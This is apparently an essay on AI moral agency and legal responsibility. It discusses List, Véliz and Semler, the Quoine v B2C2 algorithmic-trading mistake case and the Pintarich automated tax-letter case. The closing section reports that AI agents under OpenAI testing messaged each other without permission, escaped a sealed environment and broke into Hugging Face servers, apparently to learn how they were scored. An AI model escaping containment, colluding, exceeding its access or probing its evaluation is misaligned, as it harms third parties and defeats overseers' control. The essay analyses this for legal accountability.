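List and Pettit argue that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List's 2021 paper extends this account to AI. He argues that an agent can be made of neurons, circuits or an organisation of people, and he counts a company as a kind of artificial intelligence. A computer built in the right way could therefore meet the same conditions. List doesn't claim that existing systems do. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if engineers had made them moral agents or someone else had agreed to take on the liability.

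One objection to the analogy is that a company considers reasons and bears penalties through its members, while an AI system has no members. A director of the ferry company could read the inquiry's report, picture the passengers in the water and feel ashamed. If a court fines the company, its shareholders lose money, which is what the New York Central railroad complained about. The bank that runs a trading program has staff and shareholders, but they belong to the bank, not the program, and the bank can already be liable without any philosophical argument about moral agency.

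List concedes part of this in a footnote, noting that a group is made up of people, whereas an AI system is typically only created by them. List thinks this makes the machine more clearly a separate agent, because it has no members whose decisions could be mistaken for its own. That seems right, but the same difference makes it harder to show that the machine is fit to bear responsibility. The people who make it awkward to treat a company as a separate agent also supply the company's understanding, and even in the ferry table a person judged every condition.

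Recent work in anthropology gives the critics some support. Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's conceptual argument with the work of Michael Tomasello, who uses experiments to explain how distinctively human moral behaviour arises in groups. If groups can behave morally because of how humans learned to cooperate, the example of companies is weak evidence that a system with no humans in it could do the same. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that companies have conscious members even if the company itself is not conscious, and so defends the possibility of machine moral agents without relying on companies.

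### Does a moral agent have to feel?

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) argues that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma argues that these abilities require consciousness, and that praise and punishment make sense only for a being that can feel pride or shame.

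Véliz makes a more specific argument about sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to care about something.
3. Only a being that can feel can care about anything.
4. Algorithms cannot feel, so they are not moral agents.

Véliz illustrates this with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity and protects the vulnerable without feeling anything. Véliz doubts that a zombie who steps off someone's foot when she says it hurts does so because of her pain, since the zombie has never felt any. In Véliz's view, an AI system's values are at most weighted items on a list. A programmer could tell a robot not to make people cry and then add an exception for vaccinating children, but the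 robot would still be following a substitute for morality and would go wrong in the next unusual case.

Véliz's 2021 claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons has dated. People now argue with language models every day and often change what the models do, and GPT-4 stopped translating the explosives instructions after researchers added one sentence. This doesn't defeat the main argument, because a moral zombie is by definition as easy to persuade as anyone else. Véliz would say that the added sentence changed GPT-4's output without mattering to GPT-4.

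Semler replies with a thought experiment in which a team builds a robot that has everything a moral agent needs except consciousness, which Semler takes to mean felt experience. The robot can act, has moral concepts, and understands and responds to moral reasons. A moral agent also needs information that it can use in memory and reasoning, but Semler thinks a machine could have that without feeling anything.

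Acting requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which often come without any particular feeling, as when a teacher wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. A robot without feelings would not know what pain is like, but it could know that people want to avoid pain, how pain affects them and that causing it is bad. To respond to moral reasons, the robot would have to notice, for example, that a shortcut would injure a bystander, count that against the shortcut and take the longer route. It would show understanding by explaining in its own words why the shortcut was wrong and applying that explanation to new cases.

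Semler points out that people understand many wrongs they have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what it feels. Véliz had anticipated this, and holds that a person needs only some sense of pleasure and pain to work out the rest. Semler admits that everyone in these examples is conscious and that no known being understands morality without consciousness. The octopus example shows that people can extend their own experience to a very different animal, but not that they could understand the wrong if they had no experience at all.

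However, Semler reasonably asks why acquaintance with pain, if some is necessary, should help anyone understand wrongs that may never hurt, such as reading a stranger's letters without being caught. Véliz could answer that a person who has felt things cares about the stranger, and that the robot does not. Semler thinks the robot could simply want others to be well off. The argument then depends on whether wanting something without feeling anything is a form of caring, and neither has a way to test that.

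Both sides of the debate discuss psychopaths. Véliz cites them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for moral agency. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that poor self-control explains their failings. But psychopaths are conscious, so we can learn little from them about whether a being without consciousness could be a moral agent.

Himma and Véliz, unlike Johnson, leave open whether a future machine could be a moral agent. If an AI system turned out to be conscious, their main objection to calling it a moral agent would no longer apply. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an AI system is conscious.

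### What blame is for

In 1979, someone at IBM showed a slide stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Trystan Goetze recalls the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, and asks what good it would do to blame a computer, which depends on what the person blaming it wants.

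The woman whose bank refused her a roof loan because of another customer's debts might want the bank to correct the decision and stop making the same mistake. Engineers can change the software to do that, or switch it off, but they would do the same to a faulty lift without needing to blame it. She might want money for the water damage, but the software has no money to pay her. She might also want an explanation, which some programs can produce, although Goetze notes that even specialists cannot explain the results of some machine-learning systems.

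A victim who wants whoever wronged her to suffer cannot get that from software unless it can suffer. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since losing freedom is a punishment only for someone who values freedom. The argument from consciousness is most convincing on this point. Even Semler accepts that praise meant to make an agent happy would be out of place if the agent could not be happy.

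Deterrence, by contrast, can work without feelings. The trading program from the previous section made $800 from each bluff and nothing extra from a plain sale. Suppose regulators catch one bluff in four and fine the bank $5,000 each time. The fines then average $1,250 per bluff, so bluffing loses $450 on average, and a program that counts fines in its payoff will choose the plain sale. Himma's claim that punishment is rational only for conscious beings therefore seems too broad. But the fine changes the program's behaviour only if someone has made the program count it, which the bank has a reason to do because it pays the fine. A more capable AI agent might read about the fine for itself, but the fine would deter it only if it preferred that the bank not pay.

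People can also blame someone to tell them that they did wrong and to ask them to admit it and act differently. Semler's robot could do both, and a chatbot can already write a decent apology. However, a person who apologizes normally commits to acting differently, and a chatbot with no record of the conversation cannot keep a promise it made there.

Véliz worries more that blaming the machine would let the people behind it escape responsibility, which would encourage them to be reckless. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, replies that the law can hold a machine and its makers responsible at the same time. Waltermann also rejects the argument that AI systems cannot be legally responsible because they lack consciousness, free will or some other quality of "real" agents. People make the law and can attach responsibility to whatever they choose,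 as they have done with companies. But a legislature still needs a reason to make software responsible, and the software would not help with most of what the woman wants.

Goetze suggests that people should take responsibility for a system even when they could neither control nor foresee what it did. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour might not blame the parents as if they had thrown the ball, but expects them to apologise, talk to the child and help put things right. Goetze thinks a system's developers and the staff who run it are in a similar position. They should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and correct them, and replace it if nobody can explain it.

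This requires much less than guilt, and it gives the woman most of what she wants. Goetze presents it as an addition to legal liability, since an informal duty is easy to ignore. The duty also has to fall on someone who can carry it out. The loan officer could apologise to the woman, but if the officer can't change the file or the software, the rest of the duty belongs to the people at the bank who can.

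## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

When two programs make a contract, a court may have to decide what somebody knew at the time, even though nobody was watching. This happened after a company's software sold 309 ether, a cryptocurrency, for 3,092 bitcoin on a Singapore exchange one night in April 2017. The price was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and the seller sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract. As far as they knew, nobody had raised a defence of mistake about algorithmic trading before.

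### A changed password

Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Lozada, estimated that the company made about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange.

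On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some login passwords for security, but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The error alert was switched off, and nobody at Quoine noticed the problem. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders.

Two customers, Yu Tomita and a firm called Pulsar Trading Capital, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software constantly estimated what it would cost them to buy that ether back at the prices on offer. By the evening of 19 April, so few orders were left that the software classed both customers as unable to repay and began buying ether for them at the best price available. According to the trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Pulsar's purchases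 started at just under 0.04 bitcoin per ether and rose to 1 bitcoin as the cheaper orders ran out. At 11.52 pm the software bought B2C2's ether, by then the cheapest left, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

In total, B2C2 received 3,092.517116 bitcoin for 309.2518 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12.4 bitcoin. At $1,200 per bitcoin, the benchmark in B2C2's own software, it received about $3.7 million for ether worth about $15,000. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange had no check for whether the balance was sufficient and took more than 3,000. The appeal majority counted thirteen trades, while the trial judge and the dissenting judge counted seven.

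### Why the price was ten

B2C2 was also a market maker. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software, which calculated prices from the twenty best orders on each side of the market. If there were too few usable orders, the software could not calculate a price and would stop. Boonen therefore programmed it to add "deep prices" of his own to its internal list, so that it could always offer to sell an ether for 10 bitcoin or buy one for 0.00001.

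His original selling price was close to infinity. He later lowered it to about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 to 10, partly so that exchanges would not reject the order. He testified that the prices had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted them.

Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, although its own terms made filled orders "irreversible". It argued that a risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but both courts held that Quoine could not change the contract just by posting the notice. Its main remaining defence was that the trades had never bound Pulsar and Tomita because the two had made a mistake.

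### The law of mistake

The objective approach of *Lucy v. Zehmer* does not protect a party who knows that the other side does not mean what it appears to mean. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake, and Singapore law has two versions of it:

- At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it.
- In equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results, a court can set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. Lawyers call what a person ought to have known "constructive knowledge".

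In an earlier Singapore case, an employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from $3,854 to $66. Before the shop corrected it the next morning, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some of them sued to enforce their orders and lost, because they had known the price was an error.

The common-law version covers only mistakes about the terms. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. The seller could enforce the deal even if he knew about that mistake, unless he also knew the trainer thought the seller was promising old oats.

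### Choosing a person and a time

Nobody at B2C2, Pulsar or Quoine knew about the trades as they happened. A post on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2019) argued that there might then be no contract, since people who don't know the terms haven't shown that they intend to accept them. The majority disagreed and compared the programs to a ticket machine in a car park, whose owner makes an offer to every driver by keeping it ready to take money. Traders who set their programs running similarly agree to abide by the results. So a contract does not require anyone to have thought about the particular trade, though a court may look for whether an official thought about the particular case before it treats the official's letter as a decision.

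The defence of mistake depends on what somebody knew. Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, pointed out that if only knowledge at the moment of the trade counted, anyone who traded by program would be immune from the defence. Quoine suggested imagining that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the trade. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, rejected this as artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. He looked instead at what the programmer knew when writing the relevant part of the program.

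The majority kept Thorley's focus on the programmer but extended the period in which knowledge counts. Under its rule, a court considers what the programmer or the person running the program knew at any time from the programming until the contract is formed. Otherwise, a trader could discover a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and truthfully say that he had not known of it when he wrote the code. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) criticised the majority for treating the contracts as made when the programs started running. But the majority said that a contract forms when one program accepts the other's offer, even though the period for assessing knowledge begins earlier.

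The majority then asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. It held that Boonen had neither actual nor constructive knowledge. Thorley had found that Boonen foresaw an empty order book and knew that someone's error might be one cause of a trade at 10 bitcoin, but thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in any detail how it might happen. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in a volatile market, which Thorley called opportunistic but not sinister.

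There was also no evidence that Boonen learned of the fault before the trades. B2C2 had changed its software on the day of Quoine's password change, but Thorley accepted that this was routine. The email came too late to count, and the majority thought it was an odd reaction from someone who had planned to exploit such a fault.

The majority also held that Pulsar and Tomita were not mistaken about a term of the contracts. Both sides' programs had produced prices as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work. This alone defeated the common-law defence, whatever Boonen knew.

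### What a reasonable trader would have seen

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords," and thought the court should ask whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that only a fundamental error could explain the trades.

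On the same facts, this test gives the opposite result. B2C2 was connected to fifteen exchanges, so Boonen could quickly rule out a real jump in the price of ether, and in his email he blamed a breakdown. Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness should prevent it from cancelling the trades, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He accepted that cancelling might be unfair if innocent third parties had become involved. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this ruled out cancellation.

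The three rules differ most clearly when we change what Boonen knew. The table shows whether each rule would treat B2C2 as having known of a mistake.

| Situation | Thorley | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual facts | No | No | Yes |
| Boonen learns of the fault on 16 April and leaves his program running to profit from it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boonen chooses 10 bitcoin to profit from traders who, he believes, would pay it only by mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
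| Ether really becomes 250 times dearer on every exchange | No | No | No |

The words "only ever" make the majority's test very hard to meet. Suppose the printer buyers had used a program that ordered any laser printer under $100. Its programmer would know that a low price might be a typing error or a clearance sale, so he would not know that every such offer was a mistake. The buyers would probably have kept their $66 printers, although they lost their case when they placed the orders themselves. Mance objected that the test ignores the market conditions from which a trader would normally realise that something has gone wrong.

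The majority's best argument is about certainty. The traders had given up the chance to review the terms before their programs agreed to them, and it would be odd for a court to give them that chance after they had seen the result. Quoine could also have prevented the loss. Thorley listed seven precautions it had not taken, including a working alert, a limit on prices in forced sales, and a clause letting it cancel abnormal trades.

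These are good reasons to make Quoine pay, but they have little to do with what Boonen knew. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees with the outcome but argues that the courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. Dhanoa would first ask whether the party pleading mistake had taken on the risk, a test from the American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. That test would address Quoine's failures more directly, but it is harder to apply to Pulsar and Tomita, who had agreed to forced sales but had no control over the faulty software.

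The ruling made Quoine liable to B2C2 for damages, to be assessed later. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The majority recognised that the trades left Pulsar and Tomita with a shortfall, and assumed for the sake of argument that they could claim their losses from Quoine.

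### When nobody chose the price

Both courts relied on the programs being deterministic. The majority defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input and cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. The majority could therefore trace the price of 10 bitcoin back to Boonen, who had chosen that number. Thorley compared such programs to a kitchen blender. He expected the law to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

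The majority's reasoning works when a person chose the term, or at least understood the rule that produced it. This does not really depend on whether the program is deterministic, meaning that it produces the same output every time. A trained neural network can be deterministic even if nobody chose or foresaw its output. A program that adds a small random amount to each price is not deterministic, but its programmer knows the range of prices it can quote.

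Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a program on old market data to make as much money as possible. The program learns that very high prices sometimes succeed when few other orders are left, and starts to quote them. Nobody at B2C2 chose the price of 10 bitcoin or thought about who might pay it. If a court looked only at what the programmer knew during programming, B2C2 would win without needing Boonen's explanation, which is close to the immunity Low and Mik warned about.

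The majority's longer period would help here because it includes what the company learned from testing the program and watching it trade. If the records showed that most of the profit came from exchanges with broken price feeds, and the company left the program running for that reason, a court could find that it knew. The majority also accepted wilful blindness as actual knowledge. But a company that tests very little may have nothing obvious to ignore, so a rule based on actual knowledge gives it a reason not to check. Accepting constructive knowledge would partly solve this, although in equity the mistaken party must also prove unconscionable conduct.

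Mance's test would apply unchanged to the trained program, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer thought. It works best for prices, which a court can compare with the market. If two AI agents negotiated a software licence and one gave away the source code, a reasonable trader might see either an error or a concession made in return for a higher fee.

Scholars disagree about whether learning systems need new rules. Cheong and Zou argue that such systems may produce unfair results that existing remedies cannot address, and look to the American *Uniform Commercial Code* for possible solutions. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, concludes that ordinary contract law is flexible enough to handle even unexpected outputs. Zhai's view is convincing on whether a contract exists, since under the ticket-machine reasoning the owner doesn't have to predict each sale. It is less convincing on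 mistake, where five judges could not agree about a program that did exactly what its author had programmed it to do.

### Statutes and proposals

Legislation has mostly dealt with whether programs can make contracts at all. Under the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms.

The Act also lets individuals undo a transaction in some cases if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's program and it gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses how the Act's error provisions relate to AI agents that exceed their instructions, such as one that commits its user to paying for a hundred self-heating mugs of matcha tea. The rule for individuals would probably not have helped Tomita, because he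 did not enter anything incorrectly and the exchange's software placed his order for him.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, has produced a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to adopt. The Model Law has separate articles on recognising automated contracts and on attributing a system's actions to someone. A United Nations document on the project mentions both rule-based programs and machine learning. Attributing a program's order to B2C2 would settle who is bound by it, but a court would still have to decide what B2C2 knew about the other side's mistake.

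In England, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, reported in 2021 that existing principles could generally accommodate automated contracts. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* notes that the Commission also recommended clarifying some areas. It adds that unilateral mistake is difficult to apply to autonomous systems because courts have to attribute knowledge to someone. By contrast, the American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution, warned in a 2026 paper that contract and agency law are poorly equipped for autonomous agents, according to Vaughn's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*.

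Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance when either side, or the exchange, may cancel a trade. In September 2017, Quoine added a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, but this was five months after the trades in this case and did not cover them.

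## Pintarich: whether an automated letter is a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter from the Australian Taxation Office that appeared to let a taxpayer off about A$317,000 in interest. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest, because no official had reached one. The tax office therefore escaped its letter on almost exactly the ground that had failed to release Quoine's customers from their trades, namely that nobody had thought about them.

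### The letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the tax office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant, Drew Smith, asked the office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone in early December. According to the trial judgment, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2017), Pintarich described a long divorce and said he would go broke, though he could borrow against some land. He remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to the bank. Celantano's note of the call, however, recorded that Pintarich had to pay the tax itself, $821,762.75, while the office considered the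 interest. The trial judge thought the two accounts were compatible, since "it" could have meant the tax or the whole debt.

Celantano then typed some details into a template. A computer system generated a letter and sent it from another location on 8 December. The letter said the Tax Office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included an estimated amount of interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. He testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around" and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into this one.

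Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him money, and he paid on the last day. When Smith asked about the letter in February, Celantano replied that the agreement had covered only the tax. In May the office demanded $344,604.90 in interest within fourteen days. After two more requests, it cancelled a small part of the interest in May 2016, partly because its letter had led Pintarich to borrow.

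Celantano also misunderstood his powers. He thought he could cancel no more than $75,000, but he had authority to cancel any amount, so he could have done what the letter seemed to do.

### A conclusion and an act

Pintarich argued that in December 2014 the office had used up its power to cancel the interest, so it had nothing left to decide in 2016. Both sides accepted that he would win if the December letter was a decision.

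All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the office would accept $839,115.43 for everything he owed. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that there is no decision to cancel interest unless an official reaches a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had decided only to give Pintarich more time to pay, not to cancel the interest.

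The majority took these two requirements from *Semunigus*, a refugee case. On 12 June 1998 a member of Australia's Refugee Review Tribunal signed his decision and handed it to the staff for processing. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent more arguments, and the court had to decide whether they had come too late. Justice Finn said that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then doing something that makes the conclusion final. Signing the decision and handing it over was enough, so the arguments were too late. An appeal court accepted his description in 2000.

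The dispute in *Semunigus* was only about the outward act, since nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind. The *Pintarich* majority acknowledged this but saw no reason not to apply the mental part of Finn's description as well. It therefore relied heavily on words that Finn had introduced with "for present purposes".

The tax statute gives the majority better support. It allows the office to cancel interest on a late payment only if the Commissioner is "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances make cancelling it fair. Parliament presumably wanted somebody to consider whether the taxpayer deserved relief. The majority mentioned this as a possible further reason but did not rely on it.

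### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr accepted Finn's description of how officials usually decide, but thought it "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already made decisions in bulk by computer, with people involved only if somebody asked for a review. Kerr would ask whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision.

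The letter passed that test. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, he was handling Pintarich's request, and he meant to send a letter about it. Kerr saw nothing that should have warned Pintarich that the letter was wrong. He compared Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong wording and signs it without checking. An agency should not be able to disown such a letter by saying its officer had something else in mind. A court order that fails to express what the judge intended is still an order, although there are procedures for correcting it.

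Kerr also found it artificial to treat the half of the letter that gave Pintarich time to pay as a decision and disregard the other half. And he worried about the bank, which might not have lent the money if it had known about the remaining debt.

### Two taxpayers with the same letter

Suppose two taxpayers receive letters identical to Pintarich's. The officer who sent the first letter considered the request and chose to cancel the interest, while the officer who sent the second picked the wrong template. Under the majority's rule, only the second taxpayer still owes the interest, which is more than $300,000, but neither can tell from the letter whether they owe it. That depends on what the officer was thinking, and the main witness is the officer, who works for the agency claiming the money.

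In Pintarich's case, there was little reason to doubt Celantano's evidence. His notes supported it, and he went on working on the interest request for months. But the rule also means that the less an agency's officers think about its letters, the more easily it can disown them. This resembles the problem in *Quoine*, where a company benefits from not checking its program because the rule is based on actual knowledge.

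The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this because people and automated systems increasingly make decisions together.

Kerr's rule also has a drawback. If a programmer put the sentence about interest into the wrong template for a week, the office might have to forgive thousands of debts that nobody had chosen to forgive, and other taxpayers would bear the loss. But the rule would not protect someone who had reason to suspect a mistake, or cover an official with no apparent power over the matter, such as a dog catcher who issues a tax demand.

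Pintarich himself may have had reason to be suspicious. According to his notes, Celantano told Smith, the accountant, that the interest was still under review. The office also sent Pintarich three statements before he paid, all showing the larger debt. The statements are weak evidence, because someone who expected the interest to be removed once he paid would also expect to see it on his account until then. The conversation with Smith is stronger evidence, but Kerr did not discuss it separately.

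The office might also have won under Kerr's approach by arguing that Celantano decided to cancel the interest but did so unlawfully, because he never considered the conditions in the statute. In Australian law, an agency can sometimes treat its own decision as having no effect if it made a serious legal error in reaching it. The office chose not to make this argument. Under Kerr's rule, an agency would therefore not be bound by every mistake, but it would have to identify a legal error instead of denying that it had decided anything.

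At the appeal hearing, the judges themselves asked about two other arguments Pintarich might have had, one based on contract and the other on estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. All three refused to let him add these grounds, because the tax office would have run its case differently if he had raised them at trial. So the court never decided whether his reliance on the letter protected him.

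Kerr's rule seems fairer for a letter like this one, mainly because the officer, Celantano, had no chance to check it. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the tax office later said that its system had not let him change the wording or the interest calculation, or even see the letter before it went out. Kerr's comparison with a dictated letter was therefore too hard on him. Celantano was not a human in the loop for this letter, because he acted before it existed and it took effect without anyone acting on it. The people best placed to prevent the mistake were those who wrote the template and set up the system so that officers could not see the letters they were sending.

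### Statutes that let a computer decide

Parliament can avoid the question by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Kerr's example was section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, headed "ASIC may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). ASIC is the Australian companies regulator, which runs the register of business names. As Kerr described it, the program's decision counts as ASIC's own. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a journalist's 2017 count of 29 such provisions covering 11 federal agencies.

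These provisions are a form of attribution. If ASIC's program refuses a name, the applicant doesn't have to show that anyone at ASIC thought about it, and ASIC can't defend itself by proving that nobody did. But the provisions can support either side in *Pintarich*. Kerr saw them as evidence that the legal idea of a decision was already changing. One could equally argue that a computer's output isn't a decision unless such a provision applies, because Parliament would not have needed the provisions if it already were one.

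A provision like section 66 might not have helped Pintarich even if the tax statute had contained one. It covers programs that an agency uses to make decisions, and the tax office could have said that it used the template only to write letters. His case falls between a decision made by a computer and one made by a person, because the computer-generated letter differed from what the officer had decided.

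Such a provision also settles whose decision it is, but it doesn't ensure that the decision is good. A program can easily check whether someone has already registered a business name, but it is harder to see how a program could be "satisfied" that a divorce makes it fair to cancel someone's interest. A legislature that deemed the program satisfied would give up the individual consideration that the majority's rule protects. The legislature would also have to say whether and how the agency can correct the program's mistakes, or its provision would have the same problem as Kerr's rule.

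### The tax office's response

The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had too little prospect of success. Soon afterwards, a senator asked the tax commissioner, Chris Jordan, whether the tax office should admit its mistakes and not make taxpayers bear the consequences. Jordan "absolutely agreed", according to Accountants Daily's *A bad look*.

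The office's formal statement on the case, published in 2019, was more guarded. The office accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them, and it had replaced the unclear wording. But it also said that people could not tell from a letter's words alone whether it contained a decision, and had to consider all the facts and evidence. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, a law firm's commentary, objected that this leaves taxpayers to work out what the office has decided. The objection is fair, because the most important fact in this case was what Celantano had been thinking, and Pintarich could not have learned that from the letter.

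In answer to Kerr, the statement said that the case did not involve an "intelligent" decision-making system and that an individual officer had been responsible for the decision. That is true, as the system did little more than fill in a form letter. But the office had used the same template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018. Most of those letters presumably went to people who had no request about interest pending, but even if only a small share went to people who did, that would be more cases than the majority seems to have expected.

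The office has since changed how it handles these requests. In March 2026 the Tax Ombudsman (2026) criticised its inconsistent decisions, vague guidance and poor communication about interest, and the office accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations. *Longer wait times the ‘trade-off’ for more consistent GIC decisions, says commissioner* (Brownlee, 2026) reports that the office now has new forms and a dedicated team for requests over $2,500, and that taxpayers wait longer as a result.

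### How later courts have treated the case

Later judgments have put more weight on the outward act. In *Amir v Director of Professional Services Review* (2022), an official emailed her staff that she had "decided to conduct a review" of a doctor, but did not write to the doctor until twelve days later. The doctor argued that a legal time limit started with the email, but the Federal Court of Australia held that it started with the letter. The court approved a reading of *Semunigus* that focuses on how an official outwardly commits to a conclusion, not on the official's state of mind.

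In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia considered a case in which an agency denied making the decision that somebody wanted to challenge. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can order social media companies to remove seriously abusive posts. One of the Commissioner's officers concluded that a post by Celine Baumgarten did not meet the legal standard, but still reported it to X through the company's portal for legal requests. X blocked the post in Australia, and Baumgarten asked a tribunal to review the decision. The Commissioner replied that there was no removal order to review, because the officer had only meant to alert X to a possible breach of X's own rules. The Commissioner's *Applicants submissions in reply* to the court cited the *Pintarich* majority.

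The judges unanimously ruled against the Commissioner. They held that an officer's intention is relevant but not decisive, and that a tribunal can also consider how the recipient understood the message. They did not overrule *Pintarich*. Justice Horan distinguished it because Pintarich needed a real decision to stop the office from deciding again, whereas Baumgarten needed only a "purported" decision, one that appeared to use the legal power whether or not it was valid.

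This distinction makes it easier to challenge a government letter than to rely on one. Someone who receives an unfavourable letter may be able to have a tribunal review it even if the officer meant something else, but a person who borrows money because of a favourable letter sent by mistake may find that the letter was never a decision.

Lawyers disagree about how much of *Pintarich* survives. In *The Government is not the same as us*, Boughey (2026) thinks agencies may no longer be able to avoid review by saying that no human considered an automated output. Boughey also suggests that Pintarich might still lose because his reading of the letter may not have been reasonable, although all three appeal judges thought it was the natural one. The law firm Moray & Agnew, in *Actions speak louder than intent*, finds the two cases hard to reconcile and advises treating *Pintarich* with caution.

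But the officer in *Baumgarten* had thought about the post and chosen to contact X, and the judges relied on this in finding that she had made a decision. They expressly declined to discuss decisions made without any human thought. If a program sends a letter by itself and no statute treats its output as an official's decision, an agency can still cite the *Pintarich* majority.

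## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have been sealed and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test. No employee told them to break in. The Australian tax office was not bound by its own letter because no official had decided what the letter said, and OpenAI may escape a hacking conviction for a similar reason, though its position in civil law is weaker.

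### What the hacking law requires

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A person commits its basic offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The computer must be "protected", a term that covers practically any computer connected to the internet. A student who logs into a teacher's account with a stolen password and reads next week's exam commits the offence.

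Two of these elements are fairly easy to establish in the Hugging Face case, because the agents had no permission to be on the company's servers and they obtained confidential information there. It is less clear who accessed the servers, since the agents are not legal persons and nobody can charge them.

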